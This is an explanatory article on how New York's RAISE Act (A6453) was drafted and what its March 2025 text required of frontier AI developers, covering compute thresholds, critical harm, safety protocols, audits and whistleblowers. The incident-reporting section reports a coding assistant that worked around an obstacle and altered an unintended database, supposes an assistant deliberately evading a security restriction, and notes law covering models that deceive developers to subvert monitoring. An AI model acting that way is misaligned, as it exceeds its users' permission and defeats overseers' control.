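# Alex Bores's original drafting and introduction of New York's RAISE Act (A6453)

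## How the bill was drafted and introduced, October 2024 to March 2025

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the artificial intelligence models that cost the most to train. It began as Assembly bill A6453, which Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced on 5 March 2025. The March 2025 text required the developers of such models to write and publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and report safety incidents to the state Attorney General. It also barred them from punishing whistleblowers and from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning roughly a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Both houses passed an amended version in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and a January 2026 bill changed it again on terms she had agreed with the sponsors. Many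 published summaries of the RAISE Act describe one of those later versions.

The bill covered what the industry calls frontier models, the largest and most capable systems of their day. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so Bores used the amount of computation that goes into training a model, which is a rough measure of its scale. Engineers count this computation in FLOPs (floating-point operations), the arithmetic steps that adjust the model's internal numbers to fit its training data. A6453 set its threshold at 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million. MIT Technology Review's January 2025 article *A New York legislator wants to pick up the pieces* put OpenAI's GPT-4 at an estimated 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold for operations.

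Bores, a Democrat, has represented part of Manhattan's East Side in the State Assembly since January 2023. He has a master's degree in computer science, specialising in machine learning. Before running for office, he worked in technology for nearly a decade, including almost five years at the data company Palantir. Andrew Gounardes, a Democratic state senator from Brooklyn, sponsored the bill in the Senate.

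A New York bill needs a sponsor in each house. The two versions have different numbers, and the legislature's records link them as "same as" bills. Each goes to committee, often to several in turn, and when a sponsor amends a bill, the legislature reprints it with a letter after the number. On 12 June 2025, according to the list of actions in Plural Policy's *A 6453* (2025), the Assembly substituted the Senate's S6953-B for its second amended print, A6453-B, so that both houses acted on one bill. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or take a third course peculiar to New York, which Bores explained in May 2025 on *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The governor can negotiate changes with the sponsors and sign the bill on the strength of that agreement, and the legislature passes the changes, called a chapter amendment, early in its next session. The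 text that the two houses pass in June may therefore not be final.

### What Bores took from SB 1047

The model for A6453 was a California bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Like A6453, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training, take reasonable care against critical harms, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The bill also protected whistleblowers, set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, and created a public computing cluster for start-ups, researchers and community groups. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, both California Democrats in Congress, but it passed the legislature by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom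 vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models.

In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*, an interview of November 2025, Bores said that he wrote a first draft of the New York bill in August 2024, before the veto of SB 1047. By October the local industry was expecting a bill. The trade group Tech:NYC drew lessons from California's failure because New York legislators were "poised to consider similar legislation in Albany next session".

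Bores kept the safety plan, the outside audit and the whistleblower protections. He argued on The Cognitive Revolution that they largely matched commitments the companies had already made during the Biden administration. The law would hold companies to those commitments when they were tempted to break them, for instance by skipping a test when they were two months behind their rivals. He compared the danger to the conduct of cigarette makers and oil companies, which knew from their own research what harm their products did and denied it.

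He also kept the threshold at 10^26 operations and $100 million, the choice hardest to reconcile with the veto, since Newsom had objected to regulating by size. Bores was responding to a different complaint, that earlier regulation would have covered start-ups and other small companies. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he chose the $100 million figure to keep them out. He also exempted universities' academic research because he did not see the same incentives there to skip a safety plan. In a May 2025 coalition letter, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, opponents asked why the bill should exempt any models if models are inherently dangerous. That is a fair question about the danger, but Bores based the exemption on developers' incentives to neglect safety.

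Bores left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, which critics had said would hurt open-source developers because they cannot switch off a copy that somebody else holds. SB 1047 had an exemption for open-source models, but the argument still hurt the bill. MIT Technology Review observed that the New York draft avoided the fight entirely. Bores also left out the board and the computing cluster, for which only a general reason is recorded. He told Pluribus News, in *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill*, that he had removed the most controversial provisions to simplify compliance and concentrate on "where we think the real risk is".

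Dropping the board made the definitions harder to update. Its members would have approved changes as the technology developed, whereas A6453 fixed the threshold in statute and left any revision to the legislature. Bores seems to have accepted this drawback knowingly. In May 2025 he offered to adopt a better definition of a frontier model if industry and academia could agree on one, and he pointed to the chapter amendment as a way to do so within the year.

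The bill also differed from California's SB 1047 in smaller ways. SB 1047 had listed four kinds of critical harm, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and a catch-all for harms of comparable severity, with a damage threshold of $500 million. The March 2025 text had two kinds (harm through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and harm through serious crimes that a model commits with little human involvement) and a threshold of $1 billion. SB 1047's term "advanced persistent threat", a label for well-resourced intruders, disappeared from the January draft. The March 2025 text kept the idea in plainer words. It called for developers to guard against misuse "including by sophisticated actors", and Bores said he had nation states in mind.

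On 28 February 2025, days before Bores introduced A6453, Wiener announced new language for a California bill, SB 53, that revived parts of the failed SB 1047. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) noted that week that SB 53 kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and computing cluster but left out, for the time being, its safety reporting. Bores's bill kept the whistleblower protections and safety reporting but left out the computing cluster.

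### The January 2025 draft and its critics

The draft MIT Technology Review saw was unpublished, and the magazine warned that it could change. It was probably the version Bores had circulated in December. Its main provisions were the same as the later bill's: safety plans with testing and cybersecurity measures, third-party audits, a right for whistleblowers to go to the Attorney General, and fines.

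The March 2025 text also covered models made by knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one, or on its outputs, so that it gains similar abilities. SB 1047 had instead covered derived models when someone fine-tuned a frontier model at a cost of more than $10 million. Bores later said that the distillation clause was largely a response to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheaply trained model startled the industry in late January 2025. The magazine's article, published before then, did not mention distillation, so the clause was probably added between January and March.

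Kate Brennan, associate director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, supported holding large models accountable but thought the draft covered too few harms. She argued that it defined critical harm only in terms of catastrophes and so left out damage already under way: employers' surveillance of workers, injuries where an algorithm sets the pace of work, and the load that data centres put on local power grids. Bores did not dispute that these mattered, but he had other bills on present harms such as discrimination, and this one had a different purpose. "We're not talking about any model that exists right now," he told the magazine. In May he added that most of his colleagues' AI bills dealt with existing harms and that few people were working on the longer term. This division of labour is reasonable, though it will not satisfy someone who doubts that the other bills will pass.

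Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models and had opposed SB 1047, objected to the whole approach. Its spokesperson had not seen the draft but said that good regulation should focus on "specific applications rather than broad model categories", which is close to what Newsom had written in his veto. The article includes no direct reply from Bores, but one could reply that a rule about applications works well for a hiring tool or a medical device, where a known business puts a model to a known use. It does much less about a stranger who asks a general-purpose model for help with a pathogen, which was the sort of case Bores had in mind.

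Other early responses were milder. Edward Ra, a Republican assemblymember who co-chairs a caucus of younger legislators with Bores, had not read the draft but had no general objection to requiring safety plans. Scott Kohler of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who had followed SB 1047, wanted the next debate to be clearer about how severe, likely and imminent the harms were. Brennan expected a "massive lobbying reaction" to even the lightest rules, and Wiener advised his New York colleagues to brace themselves.

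### Who shaped the text

Bores told Tech Brew that he sent the August 2024 draft to all the major developers, the companies he meant to regulate, and received their edits. He said he wrote a second draft in December, collected another round of edits, and published the bill in March. When opponents later called the bill rushed, the newsletter Transformer pointed out in *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* that it had first covered the bill in January.

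Bores said in May 2025 that he had incorporated "probably 90%" of what industry sent him. That is his own estimate, and it includes comments that arrived after March. Outsiders cannot match clauses to the companies that asked for them, because the marked-up copies went privately to his office. The percentage also doesn't show how much the edits changed the bill, since a sponsor could reach the same figure by accepting ninety corrections of wording and refusing ten requests to delete the audit or the fines. The consultation does show that the developers had seen these provisions before March 2025.

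Bores said that sponsors of frontier-model bills in about six states shared a group text, where they were already discussing how to keep their rules similar.

The role of advocacy groups is less clear. Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded, had co-sponsored SB 1047. Qureshi (2026), introducing an interview with Revanur, counted the RAISE Act among Encode's major victories. In a November 2025 press release, the Tech Oversight Project (2025), another advocacy group, named itself and Encode as supporters of the bill. These sources are good evidence that both groups campaigned for the bill, but they do not establish that either group drafted any of it.

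Bores alone introduced the Assembly bill. Gounardes filed the Senate bill three weeks later with the same wording and drafting number, LBD00047-07-5, so his version added no new provisions. Carnegie Endowment (2026) nevertheless wrote that the act "originated with" both men, and Gounardes (2025) referred to "our proposed RAISE Act" in a joint statement with Bores, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*. It remains unknown whether Gounardes commented on the 2024 drafts.

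### The sponsor's memo

In the memo that a New York sponsor files to explain a bill's purpose, Bores made an argument about human extinction. According to Pluribus News, which quoted the memo the week the bill was introduced, he credited AI with "groundbreaking scientific advances" but listed "massive cyber attacks, or even human extinction" among its risks. He cited the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in frontier AI development, and a survey from the same year. Pluribus News reported that a third to a half of top AI researchers in the survey saw a 10% chance that an AI system could go rogue and imperil humanity. Bores wrote that a 10% risk might seem modest elsewhere, but "when extinction is at stake, it is an unacceptable level of risk".

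Pluribus News did not name the survey. The description fits one by the research group AI Impacts, in which between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If that is the source, the memo's figure is about right, but "go rogue" is narrower than the question the researchers answered, since people misusing AI could also cause a catastrophe of that size. Such a survey is evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but nobody can check the 10% against past cases.

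The memo does not adequately explain how the possibility of a catastrophe justifies the bill, because it does not follow that a written plan and an annual audit would make one less likely. In a letter published by the R Street Institute, a coalition objected that the bill's proponents had not shown it would meaningfully advance AI safety. Bores responded by stressing how little the bill required. He called it the "bare minimum that New Yorkers expect" and compared a safety plan for an AI model to the requirements that the state already places on daycare centres. If the burden is that small, a modest chance of preventing a disaster is enough to justify the bill. The disagreement is then about the size of the burden, which the coalition considered much larger.

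Bores also wrote in the memo that algorithmic discrimination belonged in separate legislation and that this bill only tried to "reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all". At the time, he was also sponsoring bills on discrimination, strict liability for harms and watermarking.

*New York Poised to Enact First of Its Kind AI Safety Law*, published by the law firm Fisher Phillips in June 2025, lists further evidence in its description of the memo, such as tests by Apollo Research in which models attempted deception and self-replication. Bores may have added that material when he amended the bill, so later descriptions of the memo may not match the original.

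### Introduction in both houses

Bores introduced A6453 on 5 March 2025, and it went to the Assembly's Committee on Science and Technology. The printed bill lists him as the only sponsor (New York State Assembly, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Gounardes introduced S6953 in the Senate on 27 March, and it went to the Committee on Internet and Technology (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025).

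The New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* has an early list of 17 co-sponsors, beginning with Micah Lasher, Seawright and Paulin. The list dates from 27 March at the earliest, because it appears with S6953 as the matching bill. Lasher later beat Bores in the 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress.

MultiState, which follows state legislation, was tracking 781 AI bills in 47 states that week and called A6453 the first major AI safety bill of the year, although Illinois and Massachusetts also had bills on frontier models. Bores's memo summarized the bill as four requirements: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, do not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. MultiState's analyst added a fifth, "don't deploy unsafe models", commenting that it "seems pretty important". Bores gave much the same four requirements as the memo on The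 Cognitive Revolution in May and added, "That's all it asks".

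## Which developers the March 2025 text covered and what it required before deployment

The bill's requirements applied to "large developers" of "frontier models". The March 2025 text defined a frontier model by the amount and cost of the computation that went into it, and a large developer by its total spending on such models. Some published accounts merge the two definitions and so misstate which developers the bill covered.

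### Frontier models and large developers

Under section 1420 of the bill, as the New York State Assembly printed it, a frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. "Compute cost" meant the developer's reasonable assessment of what the computing used in training would cost at average US cloud prices when training began. It excluded salaries and data, and a company that trained on its own chips had to price them as if it had rented them.

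A model made by knowledge distillation from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model, whatever it cost, if it had "similar or equivalent capabilities". The text did not define how similar the capabilities had to be.

The March 2025 text defined a large developer as a company or other non-governmental body that had trained at least one frontier model costing over $5 million and had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

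Suppose a company spends $120 million training one model with more than 10^26 operations. The bill covers the company because the model is a frontier model and the $120 million exceeds both spending figures. Anyone who trains a model that exceeds the operations and cost thresholds has, by definition, spent more than $100 million on it, so the developer's spending test could change the result only for a company whose frontier models were all distilled.

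Suppose a company trains three models at $60 million each. None is a frontier model, even if all three used more than 10^26 operations. The combined $180 million doesn't count toward making the company a large developer, because only spending on frontier models counted. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) wrote in *The State of State AI Law* that the New York bill had no FLOP threshold and applied to developers that had spent $100 million in aggregate on training AI models. Their description would cover this company, but it is wrong for both the March and June 2025 texts.

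A company that spends $6 million distilling another firm's frontier model, and has no other frontier spending, is not a large developer and has none of a large developer's duties. Its model is a frontier model and exceeds the $5 million threshold, but the company's total spending is $94 million short of the required $100 million.

That result fits poorly with Bores's stated reason for the distillation clause, which was DeepSeek. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) notes that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling ChatGPT, but the $100 million total leaves out companies that cheaply copy a rival's model. In practice, the clause would mostly have covered the smaller models that large developers distil from their own flagships. The March 2025 text set no minimum cost for those models, so a model distilled for $1 million came under the same duties as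 the original model. The June 2025 text added a minimum of $5 million.

The bill exempted accredited colleges and universities only for their academic research. The exemption would not have covered a university's work training a frontier model to sell, and it did not apply to independent non-profit laboratories.

If a developer transferred its full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none, the recipient replaced it as the large developer from then on, even if the recipient had spent nothing on training. An ordinary licence did not transfer this status, because the original developer kept its rights.

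### What 10^26 operations cost

The $100 million threshold was set in dollars, so the amount of computing it represented depended on the price of renting chips. The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they run, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, puts the top speed of Nvidia's B200 chip at 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second and uses 30% as a conservative figure for the share achieved. On those assumptions, 10^26 operations take about 41 million chip-hours.

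*GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz 2026) reports that the rental price for that chip, on an index run by the company Ornn, was $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 and $4.95 in late April. A run just over 10^26 operations costs about $95 million at the March price and about $204 million at the April price. The resulting model is a frontier model only if the chip rents for more than about $2.43 an hour, so it qualifies at the April price but not at the March price.

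SemiAnalysis' *Spot-Contract Composite Index* had the B200 at $3.68 in April 2026, and *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found a median advertised price of $7.99 in November. Neither figure is obviously the "average market price" that the bill called for.

| B200 price per hour | Source and date | Cost of 10^26 operations | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.31 | Tunguz, early March 2026 | about $95 million | No |
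| $3.68 | SemiAnalysis, April 2026 | about $151 million | Yes |
| $4.95 | Tunguz, late April 2026 | about $204 million | Yes |
| $7.99 | Sarı, November 2026 | about $329 million | Yes |

Advertised prices vary widely between providers. Sarı found another Nvidia chip, the H200, at prices from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour. Most rental is under longer contracts at privately negotiated prices, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). A developer close to the cost threshold would have had some room to choose a favourable average price, provided the choice was reasonable.

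Efficient engineering, like a low hourly price, can keep a model out of scope. *Thomson* reports that one stage of training reached 56% of the chip's top speed. A developer that sustained this speed throughout training would pay about $81 million at $3.68 an hour, so its model would not be covered.

Cheaper computing could therefore take a model out of the bill's coverage without making it any less capable. Rental prices rose in early 2026, which would have the opposite effect, but the bill had no provision to adjust for a long fall in prices.

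### How many models pass the line

In January 2025, Bores said the bill was not about any existing model. As far as outsiders could tell, no model met the operations test at that time, but one did by the time he introduced the bill. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, identified the first model above 10^26 operations as Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

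By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations. It estimated that only two exceeded 10^26: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. It estimated GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25, so a model distilled from GPT-4o would not have been a frontier model. Epoch AI has since identified Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known.

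There is no firm count of models above 10^26 operations today. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 (roughly 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. These figures are based only on operations, so some of the models might not meet the bill's cost test.

The projection may also be too high. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He also thought outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's computing, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. One likely reason is that when a model's training computation is undisclosed, Epoch AI often infers it from test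 scores, which gives too high a figure for a developer that trains unusually efficiently. McCandlish's statement is still consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26 operations, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

AI Alliance (2025), an association of open-source AI developers and researchers that opposed the bill, had warned legislative leaders of this problem that June. It called operations "a bad proxy for actual risk" because better methods would produce more powerful models with less computation. The Claude figures largely support this for a threshold of 10^26, but they do not show that the bill should have failed, as the association wanted. McCandlish drew a different conclusion and wants regulators to consider what models can do as well as how much computing went into them. Anthropic has recommended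 a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026.

### Critical harm

Most of the duties in section 1421 depended on the term "critical harm", which required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. A large developer's creation, use, storage or release of a frontier model also had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm.

The harm also had to come about through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or a model's own conduct. A model's conduct counted only if the model acted with limited human intervention and a human doing the same would have committed, solicited or aided a crime under New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. This comparison to a human let the drafters avoid the question of whether software can have intent.

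These conditions exclude some very large harms. If a gang directs a model step by step through a cyberattack that costs banks $2 billion, the attack is not a critical harm, because it involves no listed weapon and extensive human intervention. The same attack probably would be a critical harm if the gang only named a target and left the model to work alone. The text did not define "limited", and many real cases would fall between these two.

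Under another clause, harm inflicted by a person who misused a model did not count as the developer's doing unless the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". That condition would not be met if a terrorist got from a chatbot only what any textbook would have supplied. In a letter on the New York State Senate's website, supporters of the June 2025 text cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of helping novices. Under the March wording, help to novices would usually matter more, since an expert might well have succeeded without the model.

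The figure of 100 came up when the Assembly debated the June 2025 text, which had kept it. Assemblymember Jacob Blumencranz asked about a model that brought down a plane with 87 passengers, which would not count as a critical harm, though a crash that killed 110 would. Bores replied that the common law already dealt with liability after the event, and that the bill identified the extreme cases developers had to plan and test for. "We had to draw the line somewhere," he said. Blumencranz called the number "a little arbitrary", and Bores answered that any number would be a choice.

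Bores could have gone further, but the duties applied before deployment. A developer whose model might crash an airliner wouldn't know how many people would be on board, so it would have to plan for a fuller flight. The same precautions would protect the 87 people.

### The safety and security protocol

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol and put it into effect. Section 1420 listed seven things that the protocol had to do:

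1. Specify reasonable protections and procedures that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm if they worked.
2. Describe the cybersecurity protections for models within the developer's control, against unauthorised access or misuse leading to critical harm, including by sophisticated actors.
3. Describe in detail the tests for whether the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
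4. Describe in detail how those tests assess whether someone could misuse the model, modify it, combine it with other software or use it to create another model in a dangerous way.
5. State its requirements precisely enough for the developer or a third party to check readily whether the developer has followed them.
6. Describe how the developer will meet its obligations under the act.
7. Name senior staff who are responsible for compliance.

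The list did not prescribe particular tests or set a level of risk at which a developer must stop. The fourth item is probably the most demanding. A malicious actor could cheaply strip the safeguards from some models of the time, as MIT Technology Review pointed out, so a developer that tested only the version it meant to release would have missed part of the danger. The item also refers to "critical risk", a term the bill never defined, where Bores presumably meant "critical harm".

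The developer had to publish the protocol conspicuously and send the published version to the Attorney General, who could ask to see the full one. The developer could redact what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, national security, trade secrets or information that other laws made confidential. The definition of a trade secret covered methods, processes and program code, so the public version could have left out much of the original. But a developer could not knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in these documents.

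The developer had to keep the unredacted protocol, with a dated record of revisions, and its test records for as long as the model was in deployment and five years afterwards. The test records had to be detailed enough for a third party to replicate the testing procedure, but the developer did not have to publish the results. Besides writing the protocol, it had to put in place "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk of critical harm.

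The developer had to review the protocol each year, taking into account changes in its models' capabilities and the industry's best practices, and publish any new version. If any of these duties strictly conflicted with the terms of a federal contract, the contract prevailed, but the bill still covered the model's other uses.

A company about to train its first covered model had a lighter duty that began sooner. If completing the model as planned would make it a large developer, it had to adopt and publish a protocol before training started. That protocol could omit the two items on testing, which is sensible because there was not yet a model to test. Once the company became a large developer, the full list applied before deployment. Established large developers had no equivalent duty before training, even though their next model was likely to be more capable than a newcomer's first.

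### The bar on deployment

Section 1421 also barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The June 2025 text kept this rule. Phillips-Robins and Singer compared that text with frontier-model bills then before the California and Michigan legislatures and found that only New York's restricted deployment.

In the March 2025 text, "deploy" meant more than "release". A developer deployed a model by making it foreseeably available to others or by using it itself, except as reasonably necessary to train, develop or evaluate the model or to comply with the law. A company that used a finished model to work on its ordinary software had therefore deployed it. Using the model to help build its successor probably counted too, because the exception for development mentioned only "the frontier model", while the exception for evaluation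 extended to "other frontier models". Covering internal use mattered because a developer may use a powerful model internally before the public hears of it. As of July 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer, no major developer carried out and published risk assessments for models it deployed only internally.

The March 2025 text did not require a regulator to approve a release. The developer assessed its own model, and the Attorney General could challenge that assessment in court and seek a fine or an injunction. MultiState described the June 2025 version as applying to a model "that the developer determines" to be too dangerous. The March text did not include that wording, and a developer's sincere belief that its model was safe would not by itself have shown that it had complied.

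The text did not define "unreasonable" either. *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, objected that without examples, metrics or probability thresholds, the Attorney General would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. The commentary was published after the bill passed in June 2025, but it mixes versions of the bill, listing an annual independent review that the legislature had by then removed. It also gives the threshold for critical harm as 100 million people instead of 100.

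The complaint about vagueness is fair, but it overstates the Attorney General's power under the March 2025 text, which let the Attorney General sue and left the decision to a court. Reason Foundation expected agencies to settle the standard through rule-making, but the text didn't provide for that. Courts have long experience judging reasonableness in negligence cases, where they weigh the likelihood and gravity of a harm against the burden of avoiding it, usually after an accident. Here the state would have had to prove that a release carried too great a risk of a disaster that had not happened, with no record of similar disasters to use as evidence. That difficulty would have protected developers in court, though a cautious company might still have delayed a release to avoid being sued.

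The protocol had to describe how the developer tested for unreasonable risk, so the developer would have had to commit to a working definition before the Attorney General could dispute one. A numerical threshold would have looked more precise, but nobody knows how to measure the probability that a given model will lead to a biological attack. The commentary quotes Bores's argument for holding companies to their voluntary safety plans, which explains why he wanted a legal standard but does not clarify it.

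AI Alliance objected on different grounds, writing on 10 June 2025 that the bar would act as a "de facto ban" on large open-source models. It argued that developers could not foresee every later use of a published model and should not bear the risks that other people take. Its complaint about an untested standard of what developers could "reasonably foresee and prevent" fits the amended clause on human actors, which depended on whether the misuse was foreseeable and preventable. The March clause depended only on whether the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely.

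The March 2025 text covered open models. Its definition of "deploy" included making a model available for modification and copying, and it had no open-source exemption. But developers had to forecast only uses that could lead to critical harm, and the cybersecurity item applied only to models within their control. The bill also created no new right for victims to claim damages, so the association overstated the case when it wrote of liability for downstream harms. A start-up that adapted an open model would rarely have had duties of its own, because it would not have spent $100 million on frontier models.

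The immediate effect would also have been small. Epoch AI estimated in mid-2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, one of the largest open models, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold. The association was right that the rule would be harder to satisfy for an open model above the threshold than for a closed one, because the developer cannot withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous. Supporters could reasonably see this inability to withdraw a model as the best argument for the rule.

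## Audits, incident reports and penalties in the March 2025 text

To find out whether a developer was complying with the March 2025 text, the Attorney General would have relied on an outside auditor's yearly report, incidents the developer disclosed, and employees who came forward. The text gave the Attorney General no power to inspect a developer's offices or test its models.

### The yearly audit

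The bill required every large developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with section 1421, which required a safety and security protocol, barred dangerous deployments and required incident reporting. This duty began when the act took effect (90 days after becoming law) or 90 days after a company first became a large developer, whichever was later. The audit did not cover the whistleblower rules in section 1422.

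The auditor could see whatever unredacted material the work required. The report had to assess in detail what the developer had done to comply, identify any violations and recommend improvements. It also had to cover internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for compliance. The lead auditor had to sign it. The developer then published the report, with the same kinds of redaction as the protocol, and sent that version to the Attorney General, who could ask for the full report.

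On The Cognitive Revolution, Bores compared the bill's audits to SOC 2, a common type of outside audit of a company's data security. He pointed out that the companies his bill covered already demanded SOC 2 audits of their suppliers. But SOC 2 auditors work to established professional criteria, while the bill required auditors of AI developers only to follow "best practices". The trade group Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025), which responded to the first amended version, objected that there was no adequate industry of such auditors and no consensus on the standards they should apply. This was a serious practical problem because established developers would have needed an auditor about three months after the governor signed the bill.

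The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, said that organisations that test AI models are careful about what they say in public because they depend on the developers for access. Bores agreed that auditors might become too close to the companies they audited, but he preferred to watch for this rather than legislate in advance. The developer would have chosen and paid its own auditor, and the text had no rules on conflicts of interest. Readers could have criticised a lenient report to some extent once it was published, but they could not have judged the parts the developer redacted.

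Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thought the audit made other parts of the bill redundant. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he asked why a developer that had passed its audit should still have to meet a separate reasonableness standard for deployment. One answer is that an auditor who approves a company's procedures in January cannot vouch for a model the company finishes training in June.

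### Safety incidents and the 72-hour clock

Developers had to report each "safety incident" to the Attorney General. The term covered four kinds of event:

- a frontier model autonomously engaging in behaviour other than at a user's request;
- the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, including controls that limit how people can modify a model;
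- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

The event also had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Without this condition, a developer would have had to report every case of someone borrowing a password. In an example Bores gave, an employee forgets to log out for the night and a janitor sees some code, which would not normally be a safety incident.

The four kinds of incident that developers had to report did not include critical harm itself. If a model had helped someone kill hundreds of people, the developer had to report it only if the event also fit one of those four kinds. It usually would have, because an attacker would probably have broken the developer's terms of use. The June 2025 text removed the doubt by adding known cases of critical harm to the definition.

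Suppose, for example, that a developer's tests found that its model, without safeguards, would substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. An intruder then copied the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring. The developer would have had to report the theft, because theft of weights was on the list and the test results were evidence that the risk of critical harm had increased.

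An incident report had to include only the date of the event, the reasons it qualified as a safety incident, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. In *RTFB*, the blogger thezvi wrote a two-sentence sample report under the June 2025 text, which required the same three items. A developer did not have to explain how an intruder got in or how the developer was responding.

The developer had 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or after learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. Suppose its security staff find records of a large transfer to an unknown server at noon on Monday, and confirm at noon on Friday that the transfer contained the model's weights. If the records were enough for a reasonable belief, counting from Monday makes the report due at noon on Thursday, while counting from Friday makes it due the following Monday.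 The text did not specify which starting point prevailed. The earlier one makes more sense, because otherwise a developer could delay its report by investigating slowly. The final law keeps a 72-hour limit, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary.

It is harder to decide when a model's own behaviour counts as an incident. Labenz described a friend's coding assistant that worked around an obstacle and changed a database the friend had not meant to touch. This arguably met the part of the definition that covers autonomous behaviour not requested by the user. Bores replied that it might, but that a minor mishap would not increase the risk of a hundred deaths.

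If the obstacle had been a security restriction and the assistant had deliberately evaded it, the damage might still be trivial, but the episode would show that the model can get around controls, which could matter in a far more dangerous setting. Developers could reasonably disagree about whether to report this or treat it as a software fault. Bores said the bill largely relied on the company's judgement.

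The March 2025 text also did not exclude behaviour that researchers had deliberately provoked in a test. The final law does exclude it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

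The Consumer Technology Association complained that the ambiguous definition of a safety incident would make developers account for "theoretical incidents" that they might be unable to track. The definition was ambiguous, as the coding example shows. But the reporting period began only when a developer learned of an incident or had good reason to believe one had occurred, so the rule did not penalise developers for failing to report incidents they could not have known about.

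### Employees who report a danger

Section 1422 defined the employees it protected to include corporate officers, as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. An outside specialist testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge would therefore have had the same protection as a salaried engineer.

Under the bill, a large developer and its contractors could not stop an employee from giving information to the developer or the Attorney General, or retaliate against an employee who did so or threatened to. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed "an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm". This protection applied even if the employer had broken no law. It did not cover disclosures to journalists or the public.

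Bores said existing whistleblower law protected people who reported illegal conduct, and that his bill extended protection to people who reported catastrophic risks that might not be illegal. This mattered because an engineer may recognise a danger without knowing whether it breaks the law.

An employee whom the developer had harmed could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case was under way. Bores said a court might order the company to take the person back, and that existing case law protected an employee's responsibilities as well as the job itself. He admitted he could not promise the system would work as it should. Labenz suggested that a company could comply on paper while keeping a returning employee out of important meetings.

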